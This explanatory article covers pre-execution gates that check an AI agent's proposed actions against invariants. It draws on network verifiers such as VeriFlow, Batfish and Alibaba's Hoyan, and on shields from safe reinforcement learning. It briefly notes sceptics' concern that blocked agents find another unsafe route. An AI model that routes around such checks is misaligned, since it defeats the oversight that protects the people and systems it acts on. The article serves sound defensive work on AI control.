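# Verifying an AI agent's actions against environment invariants before execution

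## What it means to check an action before it runs

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on its surroundings. In most agents today, a large language model chooses the actions, and each action is a tool call, a structured request to run a program or service with given arguments. A tool call might add a firewall rule, refund a customer, or delete a directory. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so engineers have begun to put a component called a gate between the agent and its tools. The gate can refuse a call before it takes effect, and the test it applies is called a pre-execution check.

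A simple pre-execution check compares the tool's name with a list or tests whether a shell command parses. A more complex check uses an environment model, a formal description of the environment's possible states and of how each action changes them. It uses the model to predict the action's result, then tests whether the predicted state satisfies an invariant, a condition that must hold at all times. The theory dates back to work on concurrent programs in the 1970s and 1980s, but it has been applied to language-model agents for only a few years.

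In each turn of the loop, the agent proposes an action, and the gate uses the model to work out every state that action could lead to from the current one. It then tests the invariant in each of those states. If the invariant holds in all of them, the gate forwards the call to the tool. If it fails in any, the gate blocks the call and returns a refusal, usually with a reason, and the agent can try something else. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that works roughly this way for jobs such as airline bookings, though it tests rules over the record of past calls rather than a full picture of the airline's database. After an approved call runs, that gate also compares the tool's real result with what the tool's description specifies and aborts the task if they don't match, since anything proved from a wrong description is suspect.

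### A payroll database behind a test server

Suppose a company let its test server connect to its payroll database years ago, perhaps to copy realistic data. An agent is now asked to let an outside contractor try some software on the test server, and it proposes a firewall change that lets the internet reach that server.

A permission list that looks only at the call allows this. *ToolFence* (2026), a design for finer permissions, criticizes lists of tool names as too coarse, because once a money-transfer tool is on the list, the model can fill in any recipient. But a finer list would not help here. The agent is allowed to edit firewall rules for test servers, and this is a test server, but the edit causes a problem because of a connection that already existed.

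A check of the resulting state catches it. Write Conn(x, y) when the rules let x open a connection to y, and define Reach by two rules:

Reach(x, y) if Conn(x, y)

Reach(x, y) if Reach(x, z) and Conn(z, y)

The invariant is that Reach(internet, payroll) is false. Before the change, the model contains only Conn(test, payroll), so the invariant holds. The proposed change adds Conn(internet, test). The first rule then gives Reach(internet, test), and the second gives Reach(internet, payroll). This violates the invariant, so the gate blocks the change.

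An intruder from the internet who takes over the test server can reach the database through the server's existing connection, so the invariant's author chose to count chains of connections as well as direct routes. Amazon engineers use a definition of the same form in a working network analyser. In *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, Backes, Bayless and colleagues define one machine as able to tunnel to another if it can connect directly or through a chain of intermediate machines. Their model combines a general specification of how network components behave with a snapshot of the particular network. The payroll check needs both, and the gate will wrongly pass the change if the snapshot lacks the old connection.

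The order of actions also matters. If the agent had first removed the link between the test server and the database, and then opened the server to the internet, the gate would have passed both calls. In the reverse order, the gate blocks the opening because the database would be exposed until the link was removed, even though the final configuration would be the same. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI in network operations, likewise calls for invariants to hold through the intermediate states of a rollout, not just at its end.

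The scenario is plausible. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a proposal for approving agents' changes to infrastructure, describes an operations agent that notices network delays and proposes a new inbound firewall rule to get around a blocked gateway. If the rule would admit the public internet, the design sends it to a panel of validators and a human. This is a reasonable precaution, but it depends on how broad the rule is, whereas the payroll invariant depends on what can be reached through the server.

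### States, invariants and safety properties

A state describes everything the model tracks at one moment. In the payroll case, it is the set of permitted connections. A transition is a step from one state to a possible next one. A state is reachable if some sequence of transitions leads to it from the start. In the mathematical sense, an invariant of a system is a condition that is true in every reachable state.

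Proving directly that a condition is an invariant means considering every possible history, so people use a stronger requirement, that every step from a state satisfying the condition leads to another state satisfying it. *Lecture 4 and 7*, notes for a University of Washington course on distributed systems, illustrates the difference with a robot on a grid. The robot starts at (0, 5) and at each step moves one square north or one square southeast. Everything within distance 3 of the origin is dangerous. "The robot is outside the danger zone" is an invariant, since no sequence of moves from (0, 5) leads into the zone. But it fails the step-by-step test, because a robot at (0, −4), a position no real run reaches, would also be outside the zone, and one step north would take it in.

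The remedy is to prove a stronger property, x + y ≥ 5. The sum starts at 5, a move north adds one, a move southeast leaves it unchanged, and every point with x + y ≥ 5 lies outside the zone. The property is an inductive invariant because it holds at the start and every permitted step preserves it. Lamport (2018), in *Using TLC to Check Inductive Invariance*, says that the invariants people care about are seldom inductive themselves, and that finding an inductive one takes practice.

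Invariants are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines a safety property as one where every run that violates it reaches a point after which no continuation could repair the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and any finite run can still be continued in a way that satisfies it. The paper also proves that every property of runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Set the contractor up without exposing payroll" combines the liveness property that the contractor eventually gets access with the safety property that payroll is never exposed. The gate enforces only the safety property, so a gate that refused every action would protect payroll but never let the contractor in.

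Some safety properties concern more than one moment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. No single snapshot of the valve can show a violation. The usual solution is to add the relevant history to the state, here with a timer, which turns the rule into an ordinary invariant. Gates for software agents routinely do this. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes an agent that may email a report to Alice at most once. The gate counts each attempt before the mail tool runs, so a failed send still counts toward the limit.

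Some rules are not safety properties of a run, and no invariant on the state expresses them exactly. For example, an assistant may be allowed to reveal when its user is free but not to let the reasons for busy slots influence which times it offers. Any single run looks compliant, because the assistant offered a slot that really was free. The leak appears only when somebody compares two runs with the same free slots and different reasons. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) prove in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that a monitor which watches one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects no violation of this kind.

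### The induction argument

Let s₀ be the starting state, and let M(s, a) be the set of states that the model allows after action a in state s. The gate follows one rule:

Pass a in s only if Inv(s′) holds for every s′ in M(s, a).

Suppose Inv holds in the initial state s₀ and still holds after n steps, in state sₙ. The agent then proposes an action a. If the gate blocks the action, the state doesn't change, so sₙ₊₁ = sₙ and Inv still holds. If the gate passes the action, sₙ₊₁ is one of the states in M(sₙ, a), and the gate has already checked that Inv holds in all of them. Inv(sₙ₊₁) holds in both cases, so by induction Inv holds after every step.

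The check does not depend on the agent's intentions, training or ability, which is most of its appeal. It provides soundness, meaning that every action it approves satisfies the rule, provided the check's assumptions hold. A sound check can still refuse any number of harmless actions.

In ordinary program verification, the transitions are fixed, and the person doing the proof looks for a condition they all preserve. A gate instead keeps the condition fixed and removes the transitions that break it, which may be all of them. Suppose the robot has a gate and starts at (−4, 0). The gate allows a move southeast to (−3, −1), since that point is about 3.16 from the origin. But from there, moving north leads to (−3, 0) and moving southeast leads to (−2, −2), both of which are in the danger zone. If the robot can stand still, it is now safe but stuck. If it has to keep moving, it will break the invariant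 whatever the gate does. To prevent this, the gate had to block the move southeast one step earlier, when the robot could still move north.

So the guarantee rests on premises, and the sections that follow test them:

- The gate knows the starting state, and the invariant holds there.
- The model includes every outcome that can really occur, including changes that other people and programs make.
- Every action passes through the gate.
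- Some permitted action always exists. (Where refusing is harmless, doing nothing counts as one.)
- The invariant states what people want.

Logic does not supply any of these. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that, although the core of their gate has machine-checked proofs, they still have to trust that each tool does only what its declaration lists, that all relevant effects pass through a point the model covers, and that calls arrive one at a time. They add that the monitor cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from the policy. An early version of their email policy let unrelated public text go to Alice because it did not require the text to come from the report.

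### Log reviews, training and a second model's opinion

Reviewing a log afterwards can use the same rules and even the same model, but it comes too late to prevent anything. It can also miss the damage. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested file edits that name their target by line number. When the file had shifted by a single line, such edits corrupted 99.1% of files and raised no error. (A warning about vocabulary: Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of 38 studies, reserve "pre-execution" for checks on a whole plan and call an action-by-action gate "runtime" verification. It still acts before each action takes effect.)

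Training instead changes what the agent tends to propose. Dantas and colleagues class it among the methods that scale well but offer no formal soundness. Training and the gate can work together: a well-trained agent proposes fewer actions that the gate has to refuse, and it probably finishes more of its tasks, which the gate does not ensure.

Asking another language model for its opinion is the method most similar to this kind of check, and the easiest to confuse with it. *VReAct* (2026), a design for agents with built-in checks, notes that "verification" in this literature covers everything from self-critique to formal proof, and requires that a verdict come from a separate component and bind the agent. A second model can meet both conditions, since it can run in the gate's place and block calls. But the induction depends on the gate having tested every next state, and a model's opinion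 is not such a test. A good model shown the old database connection would very likely spot the payroll chain, but an induction over thousands of actions fails if the model misses even one violation. Consulting a model is also slower. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into fixed checks, reimplemented a gate that consults a model and counted 347 model calls over 250 simulated airline conversations, with 74% more running time on average, whereas the compiled check decides in microseconds.

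A deterministic checker can also be unsound. Althoubi's checker for shell commands uses no model, and it catches 95.8% of invalid commands but wrongly flags 10% of valid ones. It is not sound because it lets some invalid commands through, but it is a useful filter against honest mistakes, which is all Althoubi claims for it.

People who accept the induction still disagree about how often its premises hold. Khurshid, Zou and colleagues (2013) argue in *VeriFlow* that a model built from network devices' own forwarding rules is accurate enough, and fast enough to query, for a gate to test nearly every change before it takes effect. Alshiekh and colleagues want a gate that checks beyond the next state and keeps the agent inside the winning region, the set of states from which it can avoid every unsafe state whatever the environment does. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*,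 prove the gate's code correct for any action an agent could issue, assuming effect exclusivity, meaning that every outside effect the agent can cause passes through the gate and is represented in its model. Sceptics answer that a proof about a model applies only to that model, and they point to inaccurate models, mistranslated rules and blocked agents that find another unsafe route.

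## The case from computer networks: check every change against a model of the network

The best evidence that checking changes in advance can work comes from computer networks, where operators were doing it years before language-model agents existed. Configuration mistakes can cause large outages. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, by Fogel, Fung and colleagues, cites one that caused a nationwide outage of over an hour for every Time Warner customer.

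### Forwarding tables and the software that fills them

A router or switch holds a table of forwarding rules. Each rule matches some packets, usually by destination address, and specifies an action, such as sending them out of a particular port or dropping them. The tables of all the devices make up the data plane. The control plane is the software and configuration that fill those tables. It includes the protocols routers use to exchange routes and the text files where operators set link weights, filters and preferences.

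Godfrey (2013), in *Data Plane Verification*, describes a chain in which the control plane uses the configuration to produce the forwarding tables, which determine the network's behaviour. A checker that starts from the configuration has to predict every later step, including how each vendor's software interprets a command. Starting from the tables leaves much less to predict and also catches bugs in the control software. But in a traditional network the tables change only once the new configuration is live, so checking them finds errors too late.

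Software-defined networking removes that difficulty. A central program called the controller computes the forwarding rules and sends them to the switches over a standard interface such as OpenFlow. Every rule therefore passes through the same place before it reaches a switch.

### How VeriFlow checks a new rule

VeriFlow sits there and intercepts every message that adds, changes or removes a rule, checking it before it reaches a switch. Modeling the whole network after each change and working out what happens to every possible packet is far too slow. Khurshid and colleagues note that once a network contains packet filters, even deciding whether one point can reach another is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Their method relies on the fact that most changes affect few packets and that the network treats many packets identically.

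An equivalence class is a set of packets to which any given device in the network applies the same forwarding action. One check therefore covers the whole class.

The paper's example of how VeriFlow finds the classes uses 32-bit internet addresses, written as four numbers from 0 to 255. The notation 11.0.0.0/8 means all addresses that share the first 8 bits, which are those that start with 11. Likewise, 11.1.0.0/16 means all addresses that start with 11.1. In the example, a switch already has one rule for 11.1.0.0/16 and another for 12.1.0.0/16, and the controller now sends a rule for 11.0.0.0/8.

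VeriFlow keeps all existing rules in a prefix tree, where each level stands for one bit of the packet header and each node has three branches, for 0, 1 and "either". A path from the root to a leaf spells out the packets that a rule matches. VeriFlow walks down only those branches that are compatible with the new rule, so it finds 11.1.0.0/16, which overlaps, and never visits 12.1.0.0/16, which doesn't. The boundaries of the two overlapping rules cut the affected addresses into three classes: those that start with 11.0, those that start with 11.1, and those that start with anything from 11.2 up to 11.255. (The third class therefore begins at 11.2.0.0. The paper prints 11.2.255.255, which looks like a misprint, since it would leave 65,535 addresses in no class at all.)

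VeriFlow next builds a forwarding graph for each class, with an arrow from X to Y wherever X sends packets of that class to Y. This requires a second search of the tree, because broad rules that didn't help set the class boundaries can still decide where packets go. Suppose the new rule tells switch A to send the 11.0.0.0/8 range to switch B. B has no specific rule for these addresses, so its default rule sends the packets back to A. A also has an older, higher-priority rule that sends packets for 11.1.0.0/16 to C, which delivers them. The graph for the second class then correctly runs from A to C. The graphs for the first and third classes run from A to B and back to A, so those packets would circle until they expired.

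A simple search along the arrows finds this loop. The same search finds black holes, where packets arrive at a device that has nowhere to send them, and forbidden paths, such as a route into a protected network or one that avoids the firewall. Operators can write further invariants as small programs that run on the graph. When a test fails, VeriFlow either drops the rule or installs it and raises an alarm. Khurshid and colleagues suggest that an operator might block rules that break security but just raise an alarm for black holes.

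VeriFlow can skip all the other classes because of the induction argument. A packet bound for 12.1.0.0/16 meets the same rules after the change as before, so if the invariant held for that packet before the change, it still holds. This only works for invariants that can be tested one class at a time, such as "no packet loops". It doesn't work for "no link carries more traffic than it can hold", because a link's load is the total from all the classes that cross it.

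### Speed, and the changes VeriFlow cannot refuse

To test VeriFlow's speed, Khurshid and colleagues simulated a network of 172 routers, loaded it with 5 million routing entries from real internet data, and replayed 90,000 real routing updates. VeriFlow took 0.38 milliseconds per change on average and finished 97.8% of changes within a millisecond. Searching the finished graphs took only 0.01 milliseconds of that average, so checking extra invariants would add little time. A checker that the team built on an older, general-purpose method averaged 336 milliseconds on the same network and once took 67 seconds.

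VeriFlow is fast because an update usually affects few classes. In this test, 94.5% of updates affected a single class and 99.1% affected fewer than ten. The slowest check, for an update that affected 511 classes, took 159 milliseconds.

A second test measured the effect on users. In an emulated network of 172 switches, opening a connection took 45.58 milliseconds without VeriFlow and 52.63 with it, an increase of 15.5%. A new connection needs rules on several switches, and each rule waits for its own check.

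These tests measured VeriFlow's speed, not how many harmful rules it would stop. Godfrey reports some evidence from a working network, the University of Illinois backbone, whose 244 routers serve more than 70,000 machines. The group ran VeriFlow and an earlier tool on it and found that operators had created nine forwarding loops through a seemingly simple change, adding a bypass around an overloaded security device. The tools read tables that scripts had collected from running routers, so they found errors already in the network and blocked nothing.

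Khurshid and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFlow can't block a link failure, because nobody submits a failure for approval. It can only report the effects after the failure has already affected traffic. When they removed each of 381 links in turn, 254 of the removals affected more than 1,000 classes, and checking the result took 1.15 seconds on average.

Large deliberate changes cause a similar problem. Checking time grows roughly in proportion to the number of affected classes, so VeriFlow may have to let a big change through and check it in parallel. During that period it can't block violations and can only detect them and remove the offending rules afterwards.

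The prototype also didn't support rules that rewrite packet headers, such as those that let many private machines share one public address. And it assumed a complete view of the network, which is hard to get when several controllers manage the network.

The last difficulty is timing. A controller often builds a path one switch at a time, and the path ends in a black hole until the final rule is in place. Because VeriFlow checks one rule at a time, it may report a violation that the operator would accept. Khurshid and colleagues propose that the controller's applications signal when VeriFlow should check. Delaying the check is reasonable for a half-built path, which only fails to deliver packets for a moment, but it would be a bad policy for the payroll database, because an intruder could copy the data before the agent finished and the check ran.

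### Later verifiers for faster checks and real devices

Later tools removed some of these limits. *Delta-net* (Horn, Kheradmand and Prasad, 2017) cut the average check to about 40 microseconds, more than ten times faster than the best earlier tool. Its algorithm uses the fact that packets that take different paths in one part of a network often follow the same path through the rest. Earlier tools grouped packets only if they behaved alike everywhere.

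VeriFlow and Delta-net work best when rules match only a destination address. Real devices also have access control lists, filters that can match on source, destination, port numbers and protocol at once. Each filter divides the space of packets along several dimensions, so the number of classes multiplies. In *APKeep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that with a real set of just 686 filter rules, an open-source version of VeriFlow and their own extension of Delta-net created up to 15 million classes. The tools then ran out of memory or took far too long.

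Nearly all of those classes were unnecessary. The older tools split packets wherever a rule has a boundary, even if the network treats the packets on both sides the same way. APKeep splits a class only when some of its packets start to behave differently, and merges two classes once they behave alike. In the paper's small example, with two filter rules and two forwarding rules, the older approach needs ten classes and APKeep needs four. APKeep also models forwarding, filtering and address rewriting as separate elements that it can chain in whatever order a vendor uses, so it can handle the rewriting rules that VeriFlow left out. Most checks still take less than a millisecond.

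Another approach spreads the checking across the switches. On a nine-device testbed with realistic delays between sites, the system in *Switch as a Verifier* (2022) checked 80% of updates within 5.42 milliseconds, nearly five times faster than the best centralized tool. But in that test it checked each update after applying it, so it could not block a bad update before it took effect.

### Batfish: predicting the tables from a configuration

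Many networks have no central controller. Operators edit configuration files, and the routers compute their tables by exchanging information with each other, so there is no stream of rules to intercept. Before operators deploy a configuration, they can use Batfish, a tool that Fogel and colleagues built, to compute the tables it would produce.

Batfish first translates the routers' configuration files into logical facts, such as that a link has cost 1. It also takes a description of the environment, namely which links are up and which routes the neighbouring networks announce. Then it applies rules that describe the routing protocols. For example, if n1 has a link of cost 1 to n2, and n2 can reach some destination at cost 1, then n1 can reach it through n2 at cost 2. Batfish keeps applying the rules until no new facts appear. The final facts include what each router will do with each packet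 (the data plane), which Batfish can then test.

A solver then looks for a packet that violates the property the operator wants to check. If it finds one, Batfish traces that packet through the model and shows which routes and parts of the configuration caused the violation.

The paper describes an error of this kind, based on the configurations of a large university network. Router n2 connects directly to a private network. Router n3 has a rule that discards traffic for that network, to block access from its side. Both routers advertise a route to the private network with the same routing metric, and the advertisements don't distinguish a real route from a discard rule. A third router, n1, therefore splits its traffic between the two, and n3 discards the traffic it receives. Users' connections sometimes fail, then work on a retry. Each router's configuration looks sensible by itself, and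 the error only appears when the routers are analyzed together. Batfish finds it by testing whether packets of the same flow either all arrive or all fail, whichever path they take.

In the same network, a filter on n2 mistakenly left out one of a customer's address ranges. The error had not yet caused trouble because n1 carried that traffic, but if n1 failed, the network would lose all connectivity to that range. Batfish finds such errors because it can recompute the tables with a link or router down. This partly addresses VeriFlow's first limit, because a gate can refuse a configuration that a link failure would break, even though it cannot prevent the failure itself.

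Batfish has since become an industrial product used by many large enterprises. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) reports that replacing Batfish's general-purpose logic engine with custom code made computing tables about 1,000 times faster. Batfish can now analyse networks with thousands of devices in minutes. That is fast enough to check a planned change, but too slow to check a stream of individual rules. Its predictions also depend on an accurate model of each vendor's router software.

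### What happened in production networks

Microsoft and Alibaba have run checks like these for years. Padhye, Agrawal and colleagues (2019) report in *Validating datacenters at scale* that Azure, Microsoft's cloud, has used SecGuru since 2013 to validate access control lists. Another Microsoft system, Statesman, is closer to a gate for agents. Mahajan, Rexford and colleagues describe it in *A Network-State Management Service*. Several management programs each propose a network state without coordinating with one another. One might propose upgrading the switches while another proposes moving traffic. Statesman merges the proposals into a target state that satisfies the invariants, and only then changes the network. Microsoft deployed it in ten datacenters.

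Alibaba has published the fullest record of this kind of checking. *Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes Hoyan, which simulates planned configuration changes to the network that links the company's datacenters. All critical updates go through it, and the failure rate of updates fell by more than half in 2019. *New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network has more than 2,000 routers, and that Hoyan handles on the order of 100 requests a week and prevents on the order of ten incidents a year. The share of the company's network incidents caused by misconfiguration has fallen from 56% to 5%.

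In one of their cases, an operator wanted to move traffic for a list of IPv6 addresses from one internet provider to another. Hoyan's simulation showed that the traffic would move, but also that the links to the new provider would be overloaded. The operator then added a requirement that routes for all other addresses stay the same, and Hoyan found that the change violated it. The operator had typed "ip-prefix" where that vendor's software needed "ipv6-prefix", and the router would have treated the command as permitting every IPv6 address. The operator corrected the command, and the change went in without trouble.

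Alibaba's engineers collected these figures themselves, and they had no similar network without Hoyan for comparison. Other improvements in how the company manages changes may have helped. An increase in other kinds of incident can't explain much of the drop in misconfiguration's share from 56% to 5%. If the number of misconfiguration incidents had stayed the same, all other incidents would have had to increase about 24-fold.

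### Agents that propose the changes

These checks don't depend on who wrote the change, so in principle a language-model agent could write it instead of the operator. Researchers have started to try this, though often with a check that is weaker than VeriFlow's or runs at a different time.

*An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (Lin, Zhou and Yu, 2025) describes an agent that used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to turn plain English requests into configurations for a small datacenter network. A checker tested whether each configuration was valid YANG, a standard language for device settings, and sent any errors back to the agent. Without this feedback, only a third of the configurations were valid over 39 attempts. With it, the agent corrected 87.5% of the errors within five rounds, and 76.92% of the verified configurations could then be deployed without errors.

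The remaining faults included inconsistent addresses, devices the agent had left out, and missing deny rules in access control lists. A missing deny rule is the sort of error that would expose a payroll database, but the configuration can still be valid YANG, so finding the error requires checking the resulting network. Newer models probably make fewer syntax errors, but a syntax check would not make their configurations safe either.

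In *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) gave agents a much better checker, Batfish. Their benchmark has 231 broken networks with up to 754 devices. The faults affect less than 1% of the configuration lines on average but can break up to half of the rules the network should satisfy. The agent edits a working copy and can run the checker at any point to see which rules still fail.

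Two scores measure the result, both calculated over the rules that were broken at the start plus any that the repair broke. The fix score is the share of these rules that the agent restored, and the regression rate is the share that worked until the agent broke them. For GPT-5 mini, access to the verifier cut the regression rate from 4.4% to 1.3%, but the fix score also fell, from 45.2% to 40.8%. Asadli and colleagues suspect that the feedback made the model edit more conservatively. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B improved on both scores, with its regression rate falling from 5.6% to 2.9% and its fix score rising from 18.6% to 20.0%.

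The agent could consult Batfish, but the benchmark accepted whatever repair the agent finally submitted, so the remaining regressions do not show that verification failed. A gate with the same check could have refused every repair that broke a working rule. That would have guaranteed zero regressions, but it would also have lost whatever those repairs had fixed. The test also favored the verifier in one respect, because the verifier used the same rules that later scored the repair.

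The induction argument applies only if the invariant holds at the start, and a broken network already violates its rules. Suppose the network has eight faults that each break a rule, and the agent fixes them one by one. A gate that allows only changes leading to a fully correct state will block the first seven fixes. A useful gate for repairs needs a different test, such as whether the change breaks anything that works now.

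Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, are working on this question at the level of individual actions. They replay an agent's actions on a symbolic model of an emulated network and compare the model with the emulation at every turn. This lets them calculate exactly whether each action moved the network closer to or further from a full repair, which existing benchmarks don't record. They hope to use signals of progress and harm that are available before an action runs to make agents hold back from risky actions.

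*Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom in which five agents check a planned network change. They read a description of the change, work out what it might affect, write a test plan and run the tests on a digital twin, a regularly updated software copy of the network. A person or a separate program writes the change, and a person gives the final approval. On synthetic changes and on past incidents from a large provider's network, the system detected all the errors, reached 92 to 96% diagnostic coverage, and took six to seven minutes.

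That is a good result, but it gives weaker assurance than VeriFlow because a language model decides which tests to run. Even a perfect verification tool would prove only the properties the model selects for testing. Operators could fix this fairly easily by having the twin test a standing list of invariants on every change.

All these designs need a view of the whole network, but large networks often cross organizational boundaries, and an agent may be able to see and change only its own part. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) describes EvidenceNet, a system that deals with this by splitting the check in two. Before an action runs, EvidenceNet blocks it if it targets a router outside the agent's authority, but does not predict what a permitted action will do. After the actions run, it collects fresh observations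 from every part of the network and decides whether to accept the job as complete.

The team replayed 45 recorded agent runs on small live networks. The network reached the intended state in 32 runs and failed to in 13, and EvidenceNet judged all 45 correctly. However, a harmful change has already taken effect by the time EvidenceNet rejects the job, so this part of the system doesn't replace a check in advance. The paper also gives a reason not to leave the verdict to a language model. Two models reviewed 24 sets of evidence with planted defects, such as an outdated snapshot, and approved them all, while a simple checker with rules for those particular defects rejected them all.

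The record at Alibaba and Microsoft comes from changes that people and ordinary programs proposed, so there is much less evidence for agents than for networks in general. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* reviews the field and similarly finds fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations.

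### Why networks suit the method

Several features of networks make this kind of check easier than it would be elsewhere. An OpenFlow controller has only five kinds of message for changing a switch's table: one adds rules, two modify them and two delete them. The rules are simple. They match certain packets and forward, drop or rewrite them. Vendors' control software varies widely, but their forwarding tables have much the same form, so one small model covers many devices. Installing a rule also has one predictable result, whereas many actions in other settings have a range of possible results.

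A software-defined network also has a single interface through which the controller sends every rule, so a gate there can check them all. An agent with a command line and a web browser can use thousands of programs and services, many with undocumented side effects, and it can often achieve the same result in several ways.

Refusing a change is also usually acceptable in a network. When VeriFlow drops a rule, the switches keep their old tables and packets keep flowing as before. This can still do harm, since the new rule may have been meant to route around a failed link. A car approaching a junction is different because it keeps moving while the driver decides what else to do.

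## The case from shielding: allow only actions that keep safety achievable

A moving car can be in a state that breaks no rule and still be certain to crash, so testing only the next state is not enough. A shield is a gate that permits an action only if the agent can still avoid every unsafe state afterwards, whatever the environment does.

### Braking before a wall

Suppose a vehicle moves at speed v and has d free cells between it and a wall. In each step it changes v by at most 1, then moves v cells. It crashes if it has to move more than d cells, which would make d negative.

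Under full braking, the vehicle moves v − 1 cells, then v − 2, and so on down to zero. These add up to v(v − 1)/2, so the vehicle can still stop exactly when

d ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

Now take d = 3 and v = 2. The vehicle has three options:

| Action | New d | New v | Cells needed to stop | Next-state test | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 2 | 1 | 0 | passes | passes |
| Keep speed | 1 | 2 | 1 | passes | passes |
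| Accelerate | 0 | 3 | 3 | passes | refuses |

Accelerating uses up all three cells without hitting the wall. But the vehicle is now at speed 3, and even full braking would move it two more cells, so a crash is unavoidable. The next-state test only checks whether d is negative, so it would allow the acceleration and detect the problem one step too late.

To fix this, the shield enforces the stopping condition instead of d ≥ 0, much as x + y ≥ 5 replaced the weaker condition of being outside the danger zone for the grid robot. Braking always preserves the stopping condition, because subtracting v − 1 from both sides gives d − (v − 1) ≥ (v − 1)(v − 2)/2, which is the same condition for the new distance and speed. The shield removes any other action that would break it.

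### Computing the winning region

The stopping condition in this example can be worked out by hand, but in most cases a computer has to find it. The usual method treats the problem as a safety game between the agent and the environment, which includes other people, other programs and chance. The agent picks an action, then the environment picks any outcome that the model allows. The agent wins if play never reaches an unsafe state. The method assumes that the environment always picks the worst outcome for the agent.

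*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey in *Communications of the ACM* by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, describes the standard algorithm. It works backwards:

1. Put every unsafe state in a set D.
2. Add every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment has a reply that leads into D.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

With U for the unsafe states and M(s, a) for the possible results of action a in state s, as before, this is

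D₀ = U

Dₙ₊₁ = Dₙ ∪ {s : for every action a, M(s, a) contains a state in Dₙ}.

The states left outside D form the winning region, W. If the model has finitely many states, the process stops in time proportional to the size of the model's graph.

Suppose the vehicle has a top speed of 4. The first round adds the states from which it must crash in the next step: d = 0 at speed 2, d ≤ 1 at speed 3, and d ≤ 2 at speed 4. The second round adds d = 2 at speed 3, and d = 3 and d = 4 at speed 4. The third adds d = 5 at speed 4, and the fourth adds nothing. The remaining states are d ≥ 1 at speed 2, d ≥ 3 at speed 3, and d ≥ 6 at speed 4, which matches the formula.

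So far, each action has had only one possible outcome. Suppose ice can carry a moving vehicle one cell further than intended in any step. Stopping from speed 2 may then take two cells instead of one. From d = 3 and v = 2, keeping the same speed could leave the vehicle at d = 0, still moving at speed 2, so the shield now blocks that too and permits only braking.

### What the shield guarantees

The shield permits action a in state s only if every state in M(s, a) lies in W. Under four assumptions, this rule guarantees that no unsafe state occurs, whatever the agent chooses, and that the shield always has at least one action to permit. The starting state must be in W, the model must include every outcome that can occur, the shield must receive the correct current state, and every action must pass through the shield.

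For any state in W, some action must keep all its outcomes in W, because otherwise step 2 would have added the state to D. This proves that the shield has an action to permit in every such state, which was only a premise of the induction in the first section. Every action the shield permits leads back into W, so the rest of the proof is that induction with "the state is in W" as the invariant.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove minimal interference, meaning that their shield blocks an action only if the modelled environment could then force a violation whatever the agent did next. A more lenient gate would therefore be unsafe in some environment that fits the model. But this property depends on the model's precision. Their model is a finite automaton that must allow everything the real environment can do. If it allows more, the shield can block actions because of outcomes that never happen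 in practice. If the environment does something the automaton rules out, the game counts this as a win for the agent, so the guarantee no longer covers what follows.

Planning ahead only matters if the state can get worse without the agent acting. If doing nothing always leaves the state unchanged, the agent can stay in any safe state forever. Every safe state is therefore in the winning region, so the next-state test is already a shield. A network whose links never fail roughly meets this condition, which helps explain why checking one rule at a time was enough for VeriFlow.

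With a bank account, by contrast, an action can pass the next-state test and still cause an overdraft later. Suppose an account holds $1,000, an $800 payment is scheduled for midnight, and the balance must never be negative. At noon an agent proposes to spend $300. That would leave $700, so the next-state test allows the purchase, and at midnight the balance falls to −$100. A shield whose model includes the midnight payment blocks the purchase, unless the agent has a sure way to add money or cancel the payment in time.

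### From factory supervisors to learning agents

Control engineers worked on this problem in the 1980s for factories and communication networks. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, Ramadge and Wonham (1987) treated a system as a source of event sequences and asked what a supervisor could make it do by disabling events. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, their 1989 survey, explains that a supervisor can disable only some events. Others, such as a machine breaking down or a channel losing a packet, are uncontrollable. The link failures that VeriFlow could only report are also uncontrollable events.

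A set K of permitted histories, which also contains every earlier part of each history, is controllable if no uncontrollable event can lead out of it. With L for all the histories that are physically possible and Σᵤ for the uncontrollable events, the condition is

KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K.

Even if the set of histories that the rules allow is not controllable, it has a unique largest controllable subset. The supervisor that enforces this subset restricts the system as little as possible. An algorithm finds the subset by repeated trimming, much as solving the safety game involves removing the states from which the environment can force a violation.

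Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a five-room maze. Each doorway is one-way and belongs to one of the animals, and the supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's. The two must never share a room, and both must always be able to get back to where they started. In the solution, when the cat leaves its room, the supervisor shuts the mouse in. When the mouse leaves first, the supervisor shuts the cat in and lets the mouse enter only rooms from which it can return. A plain shield doesn't require that the animals can get back, so it could let an agent enter a place where it is safe but can never finish its task.

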